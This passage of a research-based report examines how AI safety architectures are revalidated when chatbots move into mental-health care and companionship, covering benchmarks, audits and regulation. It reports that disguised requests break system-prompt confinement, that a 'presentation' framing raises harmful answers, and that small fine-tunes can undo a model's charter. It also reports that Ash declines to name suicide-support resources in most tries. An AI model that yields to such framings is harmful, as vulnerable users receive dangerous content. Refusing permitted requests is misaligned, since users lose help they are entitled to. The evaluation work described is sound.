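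Frontier AI developers do not currently give customers such documents, so a company building a companion on someone else's model has to work out most of the assumptions itself. For a crisis classifier, these would include the users' ages and languages, whether the classifier reads single messages or whole conversations, how common crises were when its developer set the threshold, and who responds to an alarm.

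### One architecture in three settings

The closest AI example of planned reuse is the Grounded Observer, developed by researchers at Yale and Kyoto universities. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how they used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming distressed children at school.

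A base model proposes a reply, and a separate observer checks it in the context of the conversation so far before the user receives it. The observer applies a set of constraints, called overlays, which developers can change without retraining the base model. Each constraint has its own tolerance, so developers can enforce a ban on harmful content strictly and a preference for short replies loosely.

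One constraint, for example, requires empathy when the user seems frustrated. The observer estimates the user's frustration and gives the proposed reply an empathy score e, both between 0 and 1. If frustration is above a set level, the reply passes when

τ − e ≤ ε

Here τ is the lowest acceptable score and ε is the tolerance. Suppose τ is 0.50 and ε is 0.05. A reply that scores 0.47 passes, though the observer may advise the base model to show a little more empathy in future. A reply that scores 0.21 fails, and the base model has to write another using feedback on what was wrong. With a tolerance of 0.01, the 0.47 reply would also fail. Developers can limit the number of attempts and provide a fixed reply to use if none of them passes.

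| | Small talk | Autism therapy at home | De-escalation at school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People having a casual chat | Adults with autism practising small talk | Children from kindergarten to fifth grade |
| Aim | A pleasant conversation with no task | Better conversational skills | A calmer child who can return to class |
| Main constraints | Brevity, tone, level of detail, staying on theme | No abrupt changes of topic or intense language; respectful feedback; staying in the role of trainer | A separate set for each activity, such as breathing exercises or storytelling |
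| Control beyond the wording | None in the text version | Whether to start a session | Whether to speak, stop or change activity |

The researchers kept the division between base model and observer, the check before each reply, and the placement of constraints outside the model. They rewrote most of what defined acceptable behaviour. Stricter settings alone would not have been enough, because some behaviour had a different effect in each place. When the small-talk robot paused while the base model rewrote a reply, people sometimes thought it was being thoughtful, but a late reply to a distressed child could seem dismissive and make matters worse. The school robot also sometimes had to interrupt a child who was fixated on one subject, which would normally be rude.

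At home, the robot started conversations itself, within a daily period the user had chosen. It could therefore say something suitable at a bad time, such as during a family conversation, and no check on its wording would prevent this. The researchers added a camera system that counted the people present and an audio classifier that distinguished live conversation from television or other media. If several people were present and seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session.

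Ramnauth and colleagues concluded that doing nothing was often the most important safety behaviour at home. A chatbot that only answers messages never has to decide whether to start a conversation, so its safety tests would not cover that decision. The new safeguard for this decision relied on sensors, which could give wrong readings when there was background noise or a person stood out of view.

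The evidence for the observer is strongest for small talk. Chatbots tend to drift from small talk into giving information and advice, and when the researchers compared the observer with a model that had only a carefully written prompt, the prompt did not prevent the drift. The school robot operated autonomously for a month, which shows that the team could adapt the architecture to a demanding setting. But Ramnauth and colleagues accept that the three projects do not prove that the observer works better than other methods. They also don't describe testing the original small-talk constraints in a home or school, which would have shown how much rewriting them mattered. The same researchers ran all three projects and knew why each constraint was there. Another company adopting the architecture would need people with similar knowledge of its own users.

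### Keeping a system in its tested domain

A developer might avoid revalidation by keeping the product within the domain where it has passed its tests. Ramnauth and colleagues explain that robot designers often do this by letting a complex controller act only while a monitor confirms that conditions are within a safe range. Outside that range, a simpler and better-understood controller takes over. Many chat products rely on a much weaker method, a system prompt with instructions on what the model is for and what to refuse.

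*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such prompts work. Its prompts for 21 assistants, including one that books medical appointments, listed allowed and forbidden behaviour and gave examples of proper refusals. Each assistant received on-topic requests, 3,351 plainly off-topic factual questions, and disguised versions of those questions. The table shows selected results in English.

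| Model | Plain off-topic requests answered | Disguised off-topic requests answered | On-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 30.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.7% | 71.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 5.8% | 81.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Lei and colleagues report that models miss an average of 12% of plain off-topic requests. That figure matches the average of the first three models in the table, which missed 83% of the disguised requests. All twelve open models in the main comparison missed an average of 30% of the plain requests and 74% of the disguised ones.

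The best commercial models did far better, and all of these models are now old, so current ones may stay on topic more reliably. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, answered 92% of the plain off-topic requests. A company that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of the confinement even if it kept the same prompt.

One lapse can also make others more likely. After a human-resources assistant based on Llama-3.3 had answered a single disguised request, its refusal rate for plain off-topic requests fell from 99.6% to 53%. A test that starts a new conversation for each question would not detect this.

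Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message for the model to focus on its system prompt. With Llama-3.3, refusals of disguised requests rose from 4% to 85%, and the assistant still accepted 98% of on-topic requests. With Gemma-3, the same reminder raised refusals of on-topic requests from 26% to 63%. A developer would have to retest even this small addition with each model.

The benchmark's off-topic questions are factual and have definite answers. Confinement is harder to judge when someone booking a medical appointment mentions that they can't go on. Even a confined assistant therefore needs a tested response to distress, such as transferring the user to staff. Confinement is of little use for a companion, because almost any subject is on topic.

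Software can enforce some limits more reliably than a prompt can, as with the eligibility checks in Dynamic Response. A developer could prevent a companion from making payments by not giving it a payment tool, but would still have to test what the companion says.

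## How much new testing is enough before reuse?

A system needs enough new testing to cover what the old results can't. If only the mix of users has changed, a developer can sometimes recalculate the old results for the new domain. New kinds of users, new harms and changed behaviour require new evidence. Testing for a rare harm can require more conversations than anyone could read before launch.

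### Recalculating old results

Suppose a developer knows how often a chatbot fails with each group of users. Its expected failure rate in a new domain is then

target risk = sum over groups of (group's share in the new domain × failure rate in that group)

A chatbot might respond badly in 2% of conversations with distressed users and in 0.1% of conversations with everyone else. If 10% of conversations in the old domain involve distressed users, the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%. If that share is 40% in the new domain, the overall rate nearly triples to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 0.86%, even though the chatbot is no worse with either group.

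The developer could get the same answer by giving each old conversation a weight, 4 for distressed users and 0.67 for the rest. This makes the estimate less precise, because a small part of the old data has a large influence on the result. By a standard approximation, 1,000 old conversations would give about as much precision as 500 from the new domain.

Demographers have made such adjustments for a century. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when these adjustments are justified, a question they call transportability. In their example, researchers have results for each age group from a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to apply them to New York, where people are older on average. Reweighting the results by age works if people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

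Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill, which rises with age but does not itself affect the outcome, and found that it differs between the two cities. They need to adjust the Los Angeles result if New Yorkers are older. But if New Yorkers are the same age and learn the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The researchers cannot tell from the data on skill which explanation is true. A chatbot developer who reweights by users' slang, as a stand-in for their age, faces the same problem.

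Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula fails for a characteristic that the treatment changes. A user's distress halfway through a conversation is one example, because the chatbot's earlier replies affect it. It is safer to group users by a characteristic fixed before the conversation starts, such as age or a diagnosis.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gives two conditions for estimating a prediction model's error rate in a new population by reweighting old data. Every kind of person in the new population must be able to appear in the old data, and people with the same recorded characteristics must have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. According to *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023), researchers can in principle check the first condition,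 but they cannot test the second without outcomes from the new population. A developer therefore needs some labelled conversations from the new domain to justify relying on those from the old one.

The reweighted estimate in the example could be far too low. If teenagers make up 10% of the new users and the failure rate for the other 90% is 0.86%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 10.8%, because the old data include no teenagers. Even if the groups are the same, distressed users might now mention their troubles in passing over many messages, and the chatbot's failure rate with them might rise from 2% to 10%. The overall rate would then be 4.1%, nearly five times the reweighted estimate. Reweighting also can't estimate the rate of a harm that the old test never recorded, such as growing dependence.

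Developers who test layers separately can't always multiply the results to estimate how well the whole system works. If a classifier catches 95% of crises and reviewers act properly on 90% of alarms, the system may still handle fewer than 85.5% of crises, because reviewers who learned from obvious crises may do worse on the ambiguous ones that a companion's classifier sends them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns against a similar step in legal work, where one study links benchmark scores to fewer faulty drafts and another measures how many faults lawyers remove. Multiplying those figures assumes that both studies apply to the same cases and that the lawyers review every system's drafts equally well.

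### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned about these problems from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan with records of which patients developed sepsis. The model had calculated a new score every 15 minutes.

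The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

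Much of the gap came from different definitions of success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated sepsis onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could so score well by predicting cases that clinicians had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical use. A safety classifier has a similar problem if its test counts only the crises that an earlier classifier caught.

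Later studies also found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Within one network of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each done so. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare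 in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more sepsis cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. Even with each system's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that one good external test is never enough, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it and repeat the test regularly. They suggest starting with past records, then running the model in silent mode, where staff don't see its output and researchers compare that output with what happens to the patients.

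A developer can also test a safety classifier silently, provided the existing safeguards stay in place for anyone in danger. Silent mode works less well for a chatbot's replies, since it can't show how users would have responded to replies they never saw. Companion apps also have no equivalent of the later medical records that usually show whether a patient had sepsis.

### How many conversations?

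Suppose a system handles n relevant conversations, such as ones in which the user is at risk of suicide, and never fails. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

So the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The table shows what this requires if 0.15% of conversations are relevant. That figure is borrowed from OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning.

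| Failure rate to rule out | Relevant conversations without a failure | Conversations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 million |

These numbers are minimums. A single failure in 30,000 relevant conversations would raise the upper limit from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. Thirty conversations with one person provide less evidence than conversations with thirty people. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure.

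The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how many people will use the product. With 1,000 relevant conversations a year, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about one failure a year. OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.2 million at-risk people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, each week. At that scale, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 120 failures a week.

#### Ways to need fewer conversations

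A developer could have a classifier pick out conversations likely to be relevant instead of reading 20 million. But this enriched sample would leave out any relevant conversations the classifier misses, which may also be the hardest for the chatbot. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of relevant conversations and the chatbot handles all of them well, but it fails in half of the rest. The enriched sample would contain no failures, while the true failure rate across relevant conversations would be 10%. To detect this, experts also have to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not select.

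Simulated users can produce 30,000 relevant conversations quickly, but the 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for simulated users. That rate can also depend heavily on which language model simulates the user, as it did in the companion tests by Liao and colleagues. Simulation is still useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a system.

Testers can learn more from each test message by sending it many times. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a dangerous answer may appear only after thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

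To avoid sampling so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then corrected for the change by weighting each answer x:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does. A harmful answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. 500 samples can then be enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applies to one message, and harmless rewording sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Also, a company that rents a model through an API usually can't alter the model's internal activity.

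In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the riskiest messages in a small test to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they predicted the highest risk among 90,000 messages from a test of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that both sets come from the same source, so it can help forecast risk as a product's use grows within its domain, but not when the product moves to another.

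OpenAI tests new models by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. In a study of GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common in 92% of the cases where its rate changed by at least half. This test uses realistic messages, but a company entering a new domain may have no conversations from it to replay. OpenAI has also tested whether about 100,000 public conversations could stand in for private ones, and cautioned that older conversations may miss current failures. Because the new model writes only one reply, the test also doesn't show how users would respond or how the conversation would develop.

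### The Ash audit

The alternative is to examine real conversations after a limited launch. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. Its model is trained to offer information about crisis services when needed, and a separate classifier screens users' messages and can display a banner with the same information.

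The researchers took 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for possible suicide risk or self-harm. Psychologists read the conversations that the model flagged but the classifier had missed. In September one flag out of four was enough, but this produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three.

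| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as real cases | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis service offered | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without confirmed suicide risk. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a conversation. Another agreed to contact someone, but Ash did not provide a hotline. The third said that talking to Ash had reduced the urge to self-harm. This user received crisis information in other conversations a few days before and after.

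The researchers report that the chatbot failed to offer a crisis service in 3 of 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. But the psychologists found 264 of those conversations harmless. All 3 failures were among the 80 real cases the classifier missed, a failure rate of 3.8% for that group. If all 456 of the classifier's alarms were correct, the audit found 536 real cases and the overall failure rate was 0.56%.

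The same figures imply that the classifier missed at least 15% of the real cases in the audit, and the chatbot made up for nearly all of those misses. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier didn't react when the user later wrote only in code, but the chatbot understood and offered crisis services. A developer who reused the classifier with a different chatbot could lose this protection.

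To look for cases that the judge had missed, psychologists read another 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated labels. They found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis services in each. The researchers conclude that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations, which follows from the 3/n rule. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved people at risk, so a chatbot that failed half of those people would have the same 0.5% overall rate. Six successes out of six leave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 46% for the failure rate among people at risk, so the random sample is weak evidence of how reliably Ash helps them.

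The audit counted any offer of crisis services as a success, even if it came too late or didn't help. It covered only suicide and self-harm, and Stamatis and colleagues say that other dangers, such as delusions or disordered eating, would need their own validation.

#### Comparison with general models

Stamatis and colleagues also compared Ash with six general models, using existing test questions instead of real conversations. On 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each repeated 100 times, 6.2% of Ash's answers were harmful, compared with 17% to 52% for the others. Adding "This is for a presentation" raised Ash's rate to 12.3% and the others' to between 31% and 76%. DeepSeek V3 gave fewer harmful answers than Ash on the original drug prompts (4.1% against 9.9%). On two further tests, all the models scored almost perfectly.

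The researchers tested every model without a system prompt or other product safeguards, so the results don't show how Ash compares with a finished product such as ChatGPT. Some of Ash's apparent safety may also be excessive caution. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the general models. The researchers acknowledge that Ash may be avoiding such questions indiscriminately.

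Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth's research. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. Still, the paper reports the three failures in enough detail for readers to recalculate the rates, and few companies have published anything similar.

### Criteria for revalidation

No single source provides a complete test plan for moving a safety architecture into care or companionship, so the table draws on several. Its combination of criteria and its pass conditions are a synthesis, not an established standard. The developer should set all numerical limits before seeing any results.

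| Criterion | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restated claim | Write down the new users, tasks, harms, length of use and available help, and compare them with the old test conditions | Every difference has a test that covers it, and every serious harm has a maximum failure rate |
| Expert-built harm list | Ask clinicians and likely users to list harms separately, then compare their lists with the policy and the classifier's taxonomy | Every serious harm has test cases and a safeguard, and the last few people consulted add no new serious harm |
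| Reset thresholds | Run the classifier silently on new traffic; experts label its alarms and a random sample of the rest | Missed cases stay below the limit even at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, and staff can review every alarm |
| Whole-conversation tests | Present the same warning signs together and scattered over many messages, and include long harmless conversations | Replies meet the experts' standard in both versions, and the system rarely interrupts harmless conversations |
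| Tested fallback | Trigger every fallback at different hours and in every country served, including after false alarms | Each referral reaches an open service that accepts the case, and a wrongly flagged user can carry on |
| Supervised pilot | Admit a limited number of users while clinicians review alarms and a random sample of other conversations | The upper limit on the failure rate is below the maximum, and the team has explained and fixed every serious failure |
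| Monitoring | Repeat the random review on a schedule and follow some users for months | Results stay within the limits, and a named person can pause the product if they don't |
| Triggers for a new round | List the changes that could affect safety, then propose a trial change to see if the release process stops it | No listed change reaches users until the team has repeated the affected tests |

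The engineering standards for reused parts explain why the claim must be restated. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benchmark average for open-ended conversation has no defensible meaning unless the developer can justify the link between the test conversations and future ones. The companion taxonomy used by Liao and colleagues shows why the harm list has to be new, but the rule of asking people until they add no serious harms is part of this report's synthesis. The choice of labellers also matters. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that laboratory ratings can mislead when the raters differ from the raters in actual use.

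The silent test and the repeated local checks come from Youssef and colleagues, and the sepsis results show why thresholds need resetting. Peart and colleagues devised the comparison of scattered and combined warning signs and recommended adding harmless conversations. Reviewing a random sample alongside the alarms follows the Ash audit. This report adds testing fallbacks at different hours and proposing a trial change, in response to failures such as Tessa's, where a helpline was closing and a new component reached users without a fresh safety test.

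Triggers for new testing should include a new underlying model, system prompt, classifier, tool, memory feature, country or group of users. Not every change requires all eight steps. A new helpline number calls for a test of the fallback, while a new model can affect almost everything.

The pilot is likely to be the hardest condition to meet. If 1% of conversations are relevant, as in Ash's random sample, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 among the relevant ones takes about 30,000 conversations in total. A small company may need to launch with weaker evidence. If so, it should limit the number of users and have more staff ready to help.

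The developer can also use the 3/n rule to decide how fast to expand. After n relevant conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, so the next n conversations should contain no more than about three failures on average. If the next stage has ten times as many conversations, that limit rises to about 30. This assumes that new users resemble the earlier ones. People who volunteer for a pilot may be less vulnerable than those who join later, so the developer should compare the groups before each expansion.

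## What do laws require when an AI system is put to a new purpose?

Laws on AI products and medical devices usually base a company's duties on the purpose it declares for its product. A new purpose can therefore require a new assessment, but only if it falls into a regulated category. Treating depression is in such a category in both the European Union and the United States. Companionship mostly is not, although California and New York now have laws on companion chatbots. The company's declared purpose does not change when users start confiding in a general assistant on their own initiative.

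### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring and education, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU laws require an outside body to assess. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must show that it meets requirements that include risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

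A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. Retraining that the provider described and assessed in advance does not count.

Another company can also take on the provider's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens when a company:

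- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a company built on a general assistant and sold the result as a treatment for depression, the product would probably be a medical device. If it also needed outside assessment, it would probably be a high-risk AI system. The company would then have the provider's legal duties for the whole system, even though someone else built most of it.

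The original provider would have to cooperate, which under amendments made in July 2026 includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The documentation and disclosures resemble the safety manual that engineers expect with a reused part. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The new provider would then have to rely on a separate rule in the same article, which requires a written agreement with suppliers about the information and access it needs.

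If the company sold the same product as a companion, Article 25 would usually not apply, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. A companion that infers emotions from a user's voice or face might still be high-risk, since the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data. The Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative AI, in force since February 2025, applies whatever the purpose, but it covers only certain practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a company to test its companion for these practices.

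The high-risk rules are not yet in force either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review notes that the later date covers medical devices. The company selling a depression treatment therefore has until then to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules, although medical device law already applies to it. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies share responsibility, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

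#### When does a changed model become a new model?

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the trained networks that many products can share. A company that modifies one becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the working test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

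Few companion makers will come near the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of conversation takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 80,000 times the fine-tuning total.

But a little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Baines and colleagues made a model largely abandon its charter by replacing 164 training examples. The compute test may be a reasonable way to decide who must document a model, but it does not show whether the model is still safe.

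### The FDA's intended-use rule

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, with some exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) need not accept the maker's own description of the intended use. The regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* relies on "objective intent", which advertising, statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale can show. A seller who intends a product for a different use than the manufacturer did must supply labelling for the new use.

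If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, the FDA can also treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. The regulation makes an exception when the company merely knows that health care providers are using an authorised device in an unapproved way. That exception does not cover consumers who use a general assistant as a therapist, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of a mental health emergency. The FDA could therefore argue that a general assistant has a medical use, but it would still have to show that the company intended treatment and not just conversation.

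#### Changes agreed in advance

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how makers of authorised devices can get some software changes approved beforehand, so that they don't have to return to the FDA each time. A change control plan has three parts: the proposed changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

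A maker can then introduce a listed change without a new submission if it follows the agreed methods and the device meets the agreed performance criteria. If the change is not listed or the device misses those criteria, the maker must work out whether it needs a new submission, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the recommendations. For example, a plan might let a company retrain a crisis classifier on new slang as long as its sensitivity stays above a set level.

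Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, told the regulatory affairs body RAPS that some companies try to use a plan to change a device's intended use. "I wouldn't do that," she said, but added that a plan might occasionally cover a change in the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients a device is for.

### One chatbot, several purposes

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot whose maker keeps expanding its use. It began as a prescription therapy for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. The committee thought such a product could widen access to care and shorten waits, but it wanted strong evidence first. It said trials should compare the chatbot with more than a waiting list, exclude as few people as possible, measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and report how often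 the chatbot misses a safety problem.

The FDA then proposed three wider uses, all without a prescription. The table gives the committee's response, from the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

| Wider use | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Treating adults who already have a diagnosis of depression | Conceivable only for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable check of the diagnosis and long-term safety data |
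| Diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Substantially riskier; current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidality |
| Diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk, requiring a very high standard of evidence |

The rows differ in who uses the software, what it decides and whether a clinician is involved, though the software could be nearly the same in all of them. The committee wanted new evidence for each step. When the FDA asked about prescribing the chatbot to children, the panel fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, according to Law360.

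Speakers disagreed about how to keep the evidence current. Dr Goodman, a committee member, asked how often a continuously changing system would need to be revalidated. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought evaluating such a system was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, wanted developers to keep testing their own systems while the FDA audited the process.

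The committee only gives advice, and Bhatt had opened the meeting by excluding generative AI tools that are widely available to the public from the discussion. The FDA (2026) followed up in August with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper rates risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of an error.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a device maker must evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplies the underlying model. The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in that model. But it did not explain which chatbots count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

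FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. Patients, health care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by late November 2026, according to the *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the congressional watchdog.

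### California, New York and the UK

California and New York regulate AI companions directly, whether or not they are medical devices. The table compares California's SB 243 with New York's AI companion law, as enacted.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Covers | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship |
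| Main exemptions | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help | Customer service; systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services, and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
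| Reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours: take a break, and this is an AI | For everyone, at the start and at least every three hours: this is not a human |
| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027 | None |
| Testing before launch | Not required | Not required |

Under both California's and New York's laws, a customer-service bot is exempt, but a company that turns it into a companion loses the exemption and needs a crisis protocol. California's definition depends largely on what a chatbot can do, so it could cover a general assistant whose maker never mentions companionship. New York's depends on how the chatbot is designed and marketed, so the maker of a general assistant has a better argument that the law does not apply.

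Neither law requires a company to show before launch that its protocol works. California expects operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and requires their yearly reports to include the number of crisis referrals, but that number doesn't show how many users in crisis the chatbot missed. Peart and colleagues point out that both laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not distress that emerges indirectly. None of their nine scenarios contains an explicit crisis, so a companion chatbot could probably fail all nine and still comply.

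In the UK, some mental health products, such as those intended to diagnose or treat a condition, count as medical devices. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, pornography providers and services where users share content with one another. Peart and colleagues report that it applies to some generative AI services but that general assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions. If Parliament extended the Act to these assistants, their providers would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. That duty would still not cover an assistant that answers a question about pasta but overlooks the user's distress, because the reply contains no harmful content.

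### Purposes that nobody declares

Many people already use general assistants in ways that these laws barely cover. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, cited by Peart and colleagues, 33% had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. In another, for the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025, 37% of 2,000 adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of those users, or about a quarter of everyone surveyed, had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI.

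No company has repurposed a product in these cases. Under the AI Act, someone who uses an assistant privately takes on no duties, and the provider can point out that its instructions haven't changed. A small company that advertises a therapy chatbot may need to run clinical trials, while the provider of a general assistant that gives similar help to many more people may not. This difference gives companies a reason to describe their products vaguely. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's committee about a grey area in which companies market products one way but people use them as mental health tools.

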